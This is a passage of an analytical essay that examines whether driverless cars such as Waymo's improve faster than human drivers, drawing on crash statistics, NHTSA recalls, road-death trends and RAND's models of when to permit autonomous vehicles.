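These figures describe a level of safety, but the rate of improvement matters more to the argument from improvement. Waymo's successive announcements don't show an obvious rate of improvement. The earliest row below comes from a December 2023 article reproduced on techyes.pages.dev (2023), and the others come from Waymo's safety page at different dates.

| Data available | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
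|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published December 2023 | 7.1 | not given | not given | 85% |
| To December 2025 | 170.7 | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% |
| To March 2026 | 220.6 | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| To June 2026 | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The slight decline in Waymo's results since 2023 does not show that its cars have become worse, because the 85 percent figure rests on about three injury crashes and the company has since changed what it measures. According to its release notes, Waymo began to weight the human benchmark by location in October 2024, which raised the human rate from 2.97 to 3.84 injury crashes per million miles. That change alone would have moved a fleet with 0.8 injury crashes per million miles from 73 percent better than people to 79 percent better. In the same release, after outside readers had questioned its data, Waymo also began to count injuries of unknown severity, which raised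 its own rate. It later added Austin and then Atlanta to the comparison.

Every figure in the table is also cumulative. The June 2026 rate includes crashes from the service's first years, so it averages over many past versions of the software, and even a large recent improvement would barely change it. Waymo says it pools the miles this way because smaller groups of crashes support weaker conclusions.

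Teoh and colleagues report each year separately. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell by about a third, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. It fell by 37 percent in Phoenix and 42 percent in San Francisco, the only two cities with enough driving to compare, so a shift in driving from one to the other doesn't explain the change. But there were only 16 crashes in 2023. If the true rate had been the same in both years, chance alone would have put at least that many of the crashes in 2023 about one time in nine. The rate of injury crashes fell more steeply, from 0.66 to 0.20 per million miles. Chance would produce a difference that large only about 3 percent of the time, though this calculation uses just 14 crashes. This is probably the best published evidence that a driverless fleet got safer, but it covers only two years.

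For a more recent estimate, we can subtract one of Waymo's totals from the next:

- By the end of March 2026 Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles over 220.6 million miles, or about 157 crashes.
- By the end of June it had 0.67 over 271.3 million miles, or about 182.
- The quarter therefore had about 25 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles, a rate of 0.50.

Because Waymo rounds its rates to two decimals, the March total could be off by up to 1.1 crashes and the June total by up to 1.4. Together, these errors could reach 2.5 crashes, which puts the quarter's rate between 0.45 and 0.54 per million miles. Waymo also reports 707 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark through March, a reduction of 81.93 percent, and 841 fewer through June, a reduction of 82.12 percent. Those figures are consistent only with 156 actual crashes through March and 183 through June. The quarter therefore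 had 27 crashes, or 0.53 per million miles, about 25 percent below the earlier average.

Chance is a bigger problem than rounding. Even if nothing about the cars had changed, a quarter this good would happen about one time in ten. The mix of cities also changed. Los Angeles, where Waymo's injury rate is above its average, accounted for 30 percent of the quarter's miles, up from 23 percent before. If every city had kept its March rate, the quarter would have had about 38 crashes, so the actual 27 is better than it first appears. But the human benchmark for San Francisco dropped from 7.25 to 6.71, which may mean that the taxis were driving more on quieter streets. One quarter like this is encouraging, and several in a row would be good evidence for premise 1.

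IIHS and Waymo both describe the record as consistent rather than steadily improving. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found crash rates 64 and 55 percent below those of human drivers, and conclude that Waymo is "maintaining a level of safety" as it expands. In a June blog post, Waymo (2026) stressed "consistency" and pointed out that its cars had meanwhile begun serving airports and a larger part of the Bay Area. Holding the crash rate steady while the driving gets harder is also a kind of improvement, but nobody has measured how much harder the driving got.

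Fixing the car's own mistakes can also prevent only some crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. In two-vehicle rear-end collisions, other drivers hit a Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo hit another vehicle twice. If engineers had removed all of the car's errors, most of the other 54 crashes would still have happened. Further gains have to come from anticipating other people's mistakes or from having fewer human drivers on the road. Supporters of a replacement rule may welcome this finding because it attributes most of the remaining danger to human drivers, but that would be an argument about how safe the machines already are, rather than whether they can improve.

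### School buses and closed freeways

The school-bus recall is a closely watched attempt to correct a driverless fleet. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the Austin school district documented 19 cases in which Waymo cars broke this rule, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. These reports led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to open an inquiry before Waymo's November 2025 update.

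A year later, on November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. The agency is examining whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and has not reached a finding. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is hidden, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

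The update may have partly worked even though most of the violations came after it. Suppose that school districts had watched for violations for three months before an update and for a year after it, and that the cars drove the same distance every month. An update that prevented 70 percent of violations would still leave more of them after it than before, because 30 percent of twelve months' worth is 3.6 months' worth. Without the total number of violations and the mileage, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell whether this update failed or partly worked. It did not prevent every violation, so Templeton's general rule that a mistake stays fixed once developers have found its cause did not hold here, for a simple traffic law that protects children.

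The case also shows a gap in the crash figures. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone isn't counted in the injury statistics, so Waymo's published rate could keep falling while this behavior got worse. Cameras and school officials supplied much of the evidence, and the fault might have lasted longer if it had affected something nobody was filming.

Waymo's June 2026 recall came after its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026) reported at least 13 such entries. Waymo prepared a software update and stopped its freeway service, according to Miller's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*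 (2026).

The pause was sensible, and a company can impose one on a whole fleet far more easily than a government could keep a class of human drivers off the freeway. But it made the fleet safer by having it do less, which is different from learning to handle a closed ramp. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so these 13 incidents would not have affected it even if somebody had been hurt. New faults tend to appear where a service has just expanded, which is also where there is the least data.

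### Regression and the miles that count

In the school-bus case, at least some of the old fault seems to have survived the update. An update can also cause a regression, making some part of the driving worse. The parts of a driving system depend on one another, and retraining a neural network on new examples can change how it responds to old ones. A car taught to be more careful around buses might start braking hard for parked delivery trucks, causing other drivers to run into it from behind. Developers rerun old scenes in simulation to catch such effects, but they can rerun only the scenes they thought to keep. Some updates deliberately change the driving style, and whether that makes the driving worse is a matter of opinion.

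For this reason, each update makes some of the earlier safety evidence less relevant. If Waymo's cars drove 200 million miles with older software, their record shows how safe that software was. How much it shows about the new version depends on how much has changed. Nearly all of the old evidence still applies after a small change to the map of one city, but much less of it does after the company installs a new set of sensors or retrains the core network.

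*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate a low death rate. If a driver kills *r* people per mile on average, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is e^(−rn). The paper takes the American rate for human drivers as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have a lower rate, they would have to travel so far without a death that human drivers would have at most a 5 percent chance of doing the same. This requires *rn* to be about 3, so *n* is about 275 million miles. If there is one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

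Waymo's 271.3 million miles come very close to the smallest of these distances. But the calculation assumes that the driver stays the same throughout, and Waymo's software has changed repeatedly. Waymo's cars drive a little over 4 million miles a week, so a release that stayed in use for six weeks would cover about 24 million miles. If it killed people as often as human drivers do, we would expect about 0.3 deaths, with a three-in-four chance of none. So if a release were as deadly as the drivers it replaced, nobody would probably be able to tell from the deaths while it was in use.

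Injury crashes give a faster signal than deaths because they are more common. At Waymo's present rate of 0.67 per million miles, 24 million miles would bring about 16 injury crashes, so the company would probably notice if an update doubled the rate. A smaller change is much harder to detect. Measuring a release's injury rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 crashes, by the same formula that gives 8.8 billion miles for deaths. That would require 143 million miles, or eight months of driving. When engineers update the software more often, each version drives fewer miles, which leaves less crash data for judging the one now on the road.

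Defenders of the machines can reasonably reply that we should judge the process that produces the releases instead of each release. Waymo reasons this way when it says that results after deployment build confidence in its approval process. Its injury rate has stayed near 0.7 per million miles through several changes of software and territory, so it is unlikely that the process often lets a bad regression through. This is a fairly strong reason to trust the company's engineering, but it doesn't establish that each version is better than the last, and it holds only as long as the same company keeps the same standards.

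### What Waymo's record says about other companies

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to companies other than Waymo, or to places where Waymo has yet to operate. They could not calculate a crash rate for any other company, because none publishes enough mileage. Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, had 41 police-reportable or possibly reportable crashes with nobody driving, 38 of them in 2023. Cruise never released the mileage needed to judge whether that is many or few.

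Cruise also shows why premise 1 shouldn't be tested on Waymo alone. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Uber had ended its own program after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. A lawmaker who expected in 2017 that all three companies' machines would improve would have been right only about Waymo, whose machines were good enough to stay on the road. Waymo's record is therefore bound to look better than that of driverless cars in general.

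Tesla needs separate evidence too. Its supervised system is only Level 2, so any crash rate for it describes a person and a machine working together. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that many drivers trust such systems too much. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's also use lidar and radar. Tesla can update its fleet as easily as Waymo can, and its engineers can log, correct and test in the same way, but these steps don't guarantee a result. Neither the IIHS study nor Waymo's data shows how safe a Tesla would be with nobody watching.

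A replacement rule would apply to every manufacturer, so lawmakers would need comparable figures from all of them. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require each company to report its mileage by month and place, and to state whether anyone was supervising. They add that reading crash reports one by one, as they did, will become impractical as fleets grow. With monthly figures, a regulator could repeat the subtraction above for every company each quarter. If companies also had to report the dates of their major updates, the regulator could compare the months before and after each one.

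## Is it true that human drivers cannot improve?

In 1921, 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In 2025, about 1.1 did. This drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that human drivers do not improve. A defender of the claim can reply that drivers have changed little, while cars, roads and hospitals have got better. That is partly right. How much it supports replacing human drivers depends on what drivers learn, what happens to that learning, and what caused the fall in deaths.

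### What one driver learns

New drivers improve quickly. Their crash risk peaks in the first two or three months after licensing and takes one and a half to two years to fall to an adult level, according to *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025). Before licensing, learners with an adult beside them crash about as rarely as adults do, according to the US National Academies. Crashes on left turns are common in the first months of licensed driving and then drop sharply, according to *Know the Risks*, a web page on teenage driving. Attitudes may change too. *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* (Day, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) followed newly qualified drivers, who described changes in thrill-seeking as well as in skill.

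*Crash rates over time among younger and older drivers* (Simons-Morton, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) has the best figures on crashes per mile. Its data come from 854 people who drove their own cars, fitted with cameras and sensors, for up to two years. The crashes ranged from minor scrapes to those that set off air bags. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had 0.95 crashes per 10,000 miles, compared with 0.50 for those aged 18 to 20, 0.37 for those aged 21 to 25, and 0.17 for those aged 35 to 55.

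Within the youngest group, though, the crash rate didn't fall significantly over the two years. The group's crashes totaled 124 in 1.40 million miles in the first year and 25 in 0.39 million miles in the second, a 29 percent drop in the rate that could be due to chance. These teenagers already had an average of 1.3 years of experience when they joined, counting supervised practice, so many had probably passed the period when drivers improve fastest.

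Formal teaching adds little to what drivers learn through practice. Akbari, Lankarani and colleagues (2021), in *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?*, reviewed seven systematic reviews and found no convincing evidence that driver education reduces crashes. In pooled randomized trials, people who took a course after getting their license had 0.98 times as many crashes as people who didn't (95 percent confidence interval 0.96 to 1.01). For school-based courses, the figure was 1.03 (0.98 to 1.08). These courses may increase crashes by getting teenagers licensed earlier.

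Lessons behind the wheel may do better. Walshe and colleagues know of only one completed trial that randomly assigned such lessons, conducted in DeKalb County, Georgia, and published in 1983. The most rigorous reanalysis of that trial found 13.1 percent fewer crashes in the first six months. Walshe and colleagues are now running a second trial with about 1,000 Pennsylvania teenagers and expect to finish collecting data in December 2027.

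Two comparisons of young drivers did not assign training or practice at random. Ohio requires lessons behind the wheel for people who get a license before 18. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* reports that 16-year-olds there had 26.0 crashes per 1,000 drivers in their first two months with a license, compared with 40.6 for 18-year-olds. The younger group ought to have done worse, but the difference may reflect how far each group drove, which nobody recorded. In Virginia Tech's *New study* (2025), teenagers with less supervised practice had 17 crashes or near-crashes per 1,000 hours of driving, compared with 12 for those with more. Parents who supervise more may also differ in other ways.

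Crash rates per mile rise again among the oldest drivers, and frailty makes each crash more likely to kill them. Akbari and colleagues discuss three reviews of retraining for drivers over 55. Two found no drop in crashes, while the most recent, which included 33 studies, was more favorable to courses tailored to the individual. The claim that human drivers cannot improve is wrong about a 17-year-old but roughly right about a 45-year-old with 28 years of experience, who has little left to gain from practice and will eventually get worse.

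### Each generation starts again

Nearly every human driver can improve without any improvement in the average, because each new driver starts as a beginner. A 16-year-old can't copy a parent's 28 years of experience, whereas a new robotaxi drives as well as the rest of its fleet on its first day. In a country where everyone drove for sixty years and had the same crash risk at each stage, the national crash rate would stay the same if as many beginners started each year as old drivers stopped.

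Drivers' average safety does change when the mix of ages changes. Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, links the rise in American deaths in the 1960s to the baby boomers' first years at the wheel. In the 1970s the same people turned 25, an age at which drivers have far fewer fatal crashes, which helped hold deaths down. New drivers will also keep arriving. *Teen driver system modeling* cites a census projection of 50 million American adolescents by 2040, up from 41.6 million in 2010.

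Premise 2 is partly right here, because governments can't make beginners experienced. But they can change the conditions in which people begin driving. Under graduated licensing, a new driver first practices with an adult, then drives alone with restrictions, typically on late-night trips and young passengers, and only later gets a full license. *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* pooled five studies and found 19 percent fewer crashes (95 percent confidence interval 12 to 25 percent). The reviewers rated this evidence low quality because three of the five studies only compared crashes before and after the change.

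Before-and-after comparisons can overstate a law's effect by including improvements that would have happened without it. *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* reports that after one 2007 licensing law, crashes fell by 37 percent among drivers aged 16 and 17, but also by 15 percent among those aged 25 to 29, who are barely affected by such laws. Relative to the older group, the teenagers' crashes fell by about 26 percent. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* instead compared monthly trends in Queensland, Australia. After the state tightened its licensing system, single-vehicle crashes per 10,000 novice licenses declined by 11.5 percent a year.

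Graduated licensing may only delay some of the crashes it appears to prevent. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* notes that a few studies found more fatal crashes among 18-year-olds where the rules were strict, perhaps because teenagers waited to get licensed until the rules no longer applied to them. Graduated licensing also works largely by keeping novices out of dangerous situations, much as Waymo made its fleet safer by suspending freeway trips. Still, teenagers today start driving under better rules than teenagers did in 1980, and those rules carry over to the next generation, though each new driver has to learn the skill from scratch.

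### A century of American death rates

The official series is the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026). The last figure below is an estimate from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026).

| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles at start | At end | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–1940 | 24.08 | 10.89 | −4.1% |
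| 1940–1960 | 10.89 | 5.06 | −3.8% |
| 1960–1980 | 5.06 | 3.35 | −2.0% |
| 1980–2000 | 3.35 | 1.53 | −3.8% |
| 2000–2010 | 1.53 | 1.11 | −3.2% |
| 2010–2025 | 1.11 | 1.10 | −0.1% |

For ninety years the rate fell by 2 to 4 percent a year, and then it stopped falling. The latest figure is better: NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from November 2026, estimates 1.02 for the first half of this year. (The first half of a year usually looks better than the whole.)

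Kahane, a retired NHTSA statistician, calculated how much of the fall came from the vehicle. Of 1,000 unbelted drivers who die in frontal collisions in cars with 1960 equipment, an energy-absorbing steering column would have saved 121, a three-point belt another 369, and an air bag another 129, leaving 381 deaths. Kahane ran this calculation in reverse, using actual deaths to estimate how many people would have died with older equipment, and found that vehicle technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. The same driver on the same roads was 56 percent less likely to die in the average vehicle of 2012 than in the average vehicle of 1955.

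Much of the fall in the death rate had causes other than safer cars. Deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 percent from 1960 to 2012, according to Safety+Health's *NHTSA: Safer vehicles have saved 600K lives*. Dividing Kahane's estimate of deaths without the safety technology by the federal mileage figures shows that the rate would still have fallen by 58 percent if cars had stayed as they were in 1960 and nobody had worn a belt. Changes in roads, medicine, law, behavior and the age of drivers therefore reduced the rate about as much as safer cars and belts did.

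Nobody has divided up that remainder as precisely. Global Highways (2013) reported on a University of Nottingham study of England and Wales that credited seat belts, child seats, better car design, stricter enforcement of drink-driving laws and speed limits, and trauma centers, which save lives without changing how people drive.

Even the half Kahane credits to vehicle technology depends partly on what people do. Seat belts account for 15,485 of the 27,621 lives he says vehicle technology saved in 2012, and a belt only works if someone puts it on. The number of lives saved each year more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, from 4,835 to about 11,300, as states passed laws requiring people to buckle up. Many of the cars already had belts. This is probably the closest human driving has come to a fleet update, since the laws changed what millions of people did in cars they already owned within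 about four years.

Cars' safety equipment has helped people outside the car much less. Only 103 of the people saved in 2012 were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), by the transportation research group TRIP, counts 7,677 pedestrians and cyclists killed in 2025, 8 percent more than in 2020. Anyone who wants to replace human drivers because they endanger *others* can fairly say that the national death rate makes those drivers look safer than they are.

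### Measures that prevent crashes

Belts and air bags help people survive crashes, but premise 2 is about causing them. Fisa, Musukuma and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, gathered 35 systematic reviews of crash-prevention measures, nearly all from rich countries. One, by Erke and colleagues, found that police checkpoints for drunk drivers cut crashes by 17 percent (95 percent confidence interval 14 to 20 percent). The estimate drops to 14 percent after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of disappointing studies to stay unpublished. Turning an intersection into a roundabout was associated with 30 to 50 percent fewer crashes.

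Electronic stability control, a form of driver assistance, had the largest effect, reducing single-vehicle crashes by 49 percent (42 to 55 percent). It brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid, while the person keeps steering.

Attempts to improve human driving can also backfire, as software updates can. In one of Erke's reviews, red-light cameras reduced right-angle collisions by about 10 percent but increased rear-end collisions by 40 percent, presumably because people braked harder, and crashes overall rose by about 15 percent. Aeron-Thomas and Hess had earlier concluded that the cameras reduced crashes with casualties. A city can't test the cameras on recorded driving scenes before installing them, as developers can with a software update.

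Several measures used together can reduce road injuries quickly. Around 1990, the Australian state of Victoria increased random breath testing and introduced new speed cameras. Serious injuries fell by more than a third in three years, although a weak economy probably helped.

Our World in Data recounts that road deaths in Britain rose in 1939, especially among pedestrians, when the wartime blackout turned off streetlights and headlights. Drivers had the same eyesight and reflexes as the month before, but they could see less of the road.

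### Reversals and better records elsewhere

The death rate also rose in the United States in 2020, without a blackout. Travel fell by 11 percent from 2019 but deaths rose by 7 percent, which raised the rate from 1.11 to 1.34 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. It reached 1.38 in 2021. At the 2019 rate, about 8,300 fewer people would have died in 2021. Cars and roads barely change in two years, so most of the increase must have come from changes in who was driving and how they drove. Smart Cities Dive (2026) cites research by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety on speeding, distraction and aggressive driving.

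If an update makes a machine worse, engineers can reinstall the old version. Nobody could reverse drivers' 2020 habits that way, and the rate did not return to its 2019 level until 2025. This supports premise 2 better than the complaint that people get tired and drunk, because it shows that gains in human driving are easy to lose and slow to recover.

Other countries' records suggest that the long American stall wasn't inevitable. According to the National Academies, traffic deaths per person fell by 43 percent in France between 1975 and 1998 and by 27 percent in the United States. Between 1970 and 2008, deaths per kilometer driven fell by about 83 percent in Japan and 74 percent in the United States. If the American rate had fallen as much as Japan's, about 12,700 fewer Americans would have died in traffic in 2008. In 2021 Japan had fewer than 3 traffic deaths per 100,000 people and the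 United States had about 13, partly because people in Japan drive much less.

The American states differ almost as widely. NHTSA estimates that in the first quarter of 2026, Minnesota had 0.47 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven and Mississippi had 1.60. The same federal standards apply to new cars in both states. If the whole country had matched Minnesota's rate, about 3,700 people would have died that quarter instead of 7,770. One quarter is a short period, and Mississippi can't simply adopt Minnesota's incomes, roads or distances to a hospital. But drivers in both states have the same kind of nervous system, and such a wide gap between them is hard to explain if human driving has a fixed level of safety.

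### The assisted driver as the rival

Premise 2, that people cannot improve, is nearly true of an experienced driver, whose nervous system cannot be updated. But the fair comparison with a fleet of self-driving cars is human driving as a regulated activity. The premise is false of that activity, because the system in which people drive can be updated. A weaker premise could still be true, that human driving improves more slowly and less reliably than machines do.

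A defender of the weaker claim can point out that much of the improvement in human drivers' record came from machinery. Passengers in a driverless taxi also have belts and air bags, travel through the same roundabouts and go to the same trauma centers. Such improvements lower the death rate for both kinds of driver, so they don't help people catch up with machines. I find no good answer to this argument when it comes to crash survival.

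 Licensing rules and checkpoints are different, because they reduce crashes that only a human driver would have.

The defender can add that human progress is slow. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) estimates that stability control saved 896 lives in 2011 and 1,949 in 2015. The benefit grows only as equipped cars replace older ones, whereas Waymo corrected more than 3,000 cars within weeks. But a fleet update reaches only cars that already drive themselves. Driverless cars would have to spread through the same slow replacement of old vehicles, even if the sale of other cars were banned, so they would take longer to have an effect than the belt laws did.

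If machinery is what makes human driving safer, automated cars should be compared with human drivers who have modern assistance. Besides stability control, that might include automatic emergency braking, which stops the car when the driver fails to react, and speed assistance, which warns a driver who exceeds the limit or holds the car to it. Speeding played a part in 29 percent of American traffic deaths in 2024, according to Roads & Bridges' *Fewer People Are Dying on U.S. Roads, but One Dangerous Habit Persists*. That is about 11,400 deaths, of which speed assistance could prevent only some, because some of the crashes would have happened at legal speeds too. Manufacturers can also update some of these systems remotely, so assisted drivers share part of the advantage that premise 1 attributes only to machines.

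Driver assistance probably doesn't make people as safe as the best self-driving cars. The insurance study that Waymo cites implies that drivers of recent car models had only about a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Even an assisted driver who crashed half as often as the average person would crash about 1.6 times as often as a Waymo, based on the 68 percent difference that Teoh and colleagues found. More assistance isn't always better, because people stop watching the road when a system steers and controls the speed for them. Emergency braking and stability control mostly avoid this problem because they act only when something goes wrong.

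The advantage of assisted drivers is that they are available nearly everywhere. A family in rural Minnesota can now buy a car with emergency braking and drive it through the snow, but no company sells them a car that drives itself entirely. On most American roads in 2026, the practical choice is whether people drive with assistance or without it.

It is uncertain how safe assisted drivers will be in a few years. If the American road death rate kept falling by about 5.5 percent a year, as it did from 2021 to 2025, it would reach 0.83 per 100 million miles in 2030. If it returned to its trend since 2010, it would still be about 1.1. The lower figure is probably too hopeful, because much of the fall after 2021 reversed the rise of 2020 and 2021.

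## Does expected improvement justify acting before machines are better?

Suppose a driving machine is still slightly more dangerous than people but improves faster than they do. Its current safety gives lawmakers no reason to adopt it, but its expected improvement might, because the lives it saves later could outnumber the additional lives lost now. In 2017, two researchers at RAND quantified a closely related choice.

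### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared policies on when companies may sell driverless cars to the public. One policy permits sales once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The stricter policies require the cars to be 75 or 90 percent safer.

Kalra and Groves (2017) describe a simple model in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. The user supplies the assumptions: how fast driving would grow without driverless cars, how human safety changes, when driverless cars arrive and how far they spread, how much extra travel they cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model then calculates each year's deaths with and without driverless cars. Kalra and Groves ran it for 500 different futures.

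They expected the cars to become safer partly by driving. Software improves as it meets new roads, weather and situations, so wide use should speed up the learning. The test fleets of 2017 were small, had trained people behind the wheel, and gathered experience slowly. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures:

| | Early sales | Late sales |
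|---|---|---|
| Sales begin | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when sales begin | 10% better than people | nearly perfect |
| Cars are nearly perfect by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The gap is 520,000 lives, or 26,000 for each year of delay. Over 30 years, early sales saved more lives than late sales under every combination of conditions Kalra and Groves explored. Over 15 years, early sales saved more lives under nearly all of them.

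Faster learning probably explains only a small part of the gap between these two futures. With early sales, the cars become nearly perfect only five years sooner, but people can start buying them 20 years sooner. RAND also calls time the most important factor.

The early cars in this comparison are also already safer than people, and nobody has to buy one. After 40 years, people still drive a fifth of all miles. The study therefore supports permitting machines that are modestly better, but it doesn't show that lawmakers should require them or that anyone should use machines that are worse. A year earlier, in a newspaper commentary, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra had suggested that cars "not quite as safe" as human drivers might save more lives in the end if early use made them improve faster. She added that a public backlash after a crash could stop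 the industry.

### What has happened to the forecast

Americans still can't buy the car that RAND's early-sales scenario put on the market in 2020. RAND's Kalra and Groves also found that waiting might lead to few additional deaths if cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but they thought this implausible. Waymo has since come close to doing it. Its cars drive only about one mile for every 16,000 that Americans drive, yet their 82 percent reduction in injury crashes on city streets already exceeds RAND's 75 percent threshold, though RAND's model counted deaths rather than injuries.

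Some critics objected less to the arithmetic than to how advocates used it. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, complained that promoters presented driverless cars as the only answer to road deaths. They preferred the Safe System approach of designing roads so that people's inevitable mistakes don't kill. Minnesota was among the first American states to adopt it, and its road deaths fell by 40 percent in ten years. Bailey and Erickson also pointed to a 2018 report from RAND and the National Safety Council on how the country could reach zero road deaths by 2050 with people still driving.

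This criticism applies more to the publicity than to the model, which lets the user assume that human drivers get safer. So far, Bailey and Erickson have also been too hopeful about the alternatives. They thought the rise in deaths after 2011 might be ordinary variation, but the national death rate was about the same in 2025 as in 2010.

Another weakness is that nobody could have enforced the 10 percent threshold. Kalra told the San Francisco Chronicle's Said (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, that no one yet knew how to demonstrate a given level of safety. By the method of RAND's earlier mileage calculation, measuring a death rate to within 10 percent would take about 35 billion miles. The model also leaves out hacking. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and stated that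 he had no influence on the work.)

Kalra and Groves were more cautious than their title suggests. They concluded that requiring machines to be only slightly safer than the average human driver may be too permissive, given what the public expects of machines, and that a "middle ground" may save the most lives (quoted in Canadian Underwriter, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, 2017).

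### Two death rates that cross

Invented numbers make the bolder case, in which the machines start out worse, easier to follow. In this example, human drivers cause 100 deaths a year. Machines doing all the same driving would cause 110 in the first year and 10 percent fewer each year after that. The figures in parentheses are running totals.

| Year | People, no improvement | People, improving 3% a year | Machines |
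|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 110 (110) |
| 2 | 100 (200) | 97 (197) | 99 (209) |
| 3 | 100 (300) | 94 (291) | 89 (298) |
| 4 | 100 (400) | 91 (382) | 80 (378) |

Replacing every driver at once causes ten extra deaths in the first year. By the end of the third year, the machines have caused fewer deaths in total than human drivers would have. If human driving also improves by 3 percent a year, roughly the American pace from 2000 to 2010, this takes until the end of the fourth year.

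A legislator who looked only at these totals might vote to replace human drivers immediately. But lawmakers could also let people keep driving while a small permitted fleet does the learning, and replace them once the machines' death rate drops below theirs. If the small fleet learns just as fast, the machines can take over in the second year, at 99 deaths. The three-year total is then 288 instead of 298. If people are improving too, the switch comes in the third year and waiting saves 12 lives. The early rule gains nothing in return for those deaths, because the software would have been just as good without them. (A fleet with 1 percent of the traffic would itself cause about a tenth of an extra death in the first year.)

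Expected improvement supports requiring replacement while machines still have a higher death rate than human drivers only if machines learn faster when they do more of the driving. Even a small difference in learning speed could be enough. Suppose that human driving doesn't improve and lawmakers wait one year. Over ten years, waiting saves lives only if the small fleet cuts its death rate by at least 8.5 percent during that year, compared with 10 percent under full replacement.

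The forecast could also be wrong. If the machines stay at 110, immediate replacement causes 100 extra deaths over ten years, unless lawmakers notice and reverse it. Waiting avoids most of those deaths. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool that lets readers run the model, describes the forces behind such projections as "deeply uncertain". Given that uncertainty, it makes sense to model many scenarios, as Kalra and Groves did, but not to impose a policy on everyone that depends on one of them.

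Kalra compared early driverless cars to new human drivers, who also need time on the road to become good. The comparison is a better argument for allowing a small fleet than for requiring machines to replace human drivers. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where much of the traffic is machines that drive like average 18-year-olds. He argues that the roads could become more dangerous for a long time, because real 18-year-olds are a small part of traffic, mature within a few years, and share the road with older drivers who often compensate for their mistakes.

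### How much traffic does a machine need to learn from?

Brad Templeton, a longtime advocate of driverless cars, argues for learning on public roads in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*. He says that simulators and test tracks help, but the surprises happen on real roads. He also expects diminishing returns. The first 100,000 miles might make a car fairly competent, the next step up might take a million, and the one after that ten million.

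If this pattern holds, developers always learn something from more driving, but each step takes about ten times as many miles as the one before. A fleet with 1 percent of American traffic would drive 33 billion miles a year, more than 160 times Waymo's present pace. If a fault killed one person every billion miles, about a twelfth of the overall human death rate, that fleet would encounter it about 33 times a year. Expanding from 1 percent of traffic to all of it would multiply the miles by 100, enough for two more of Templeton's steps.

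Two more steps could save many lives, but a replacement rule might not deliver them. Engineers have to diagnose each failure and test each correction, and having cars drive 100 times as far wouldn't make that work 100 times faster. Many of the extra miles would also repeat situations the software already handles. Other drivers contribute most to the crashes that Waymo's cars still have, so better software can remove only part of the remaining danger.

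The variety of conditions self-driving cars drive in probably matters more to their improvement than the number of cars on the road. A company would learn more about driving in snow from a thousand cars in Minneapolis in January than from a hundred thousand in Phoenix. Regulators can encourage variety by allowing small fleets in more places, which doesn't require anyone to stop driving.

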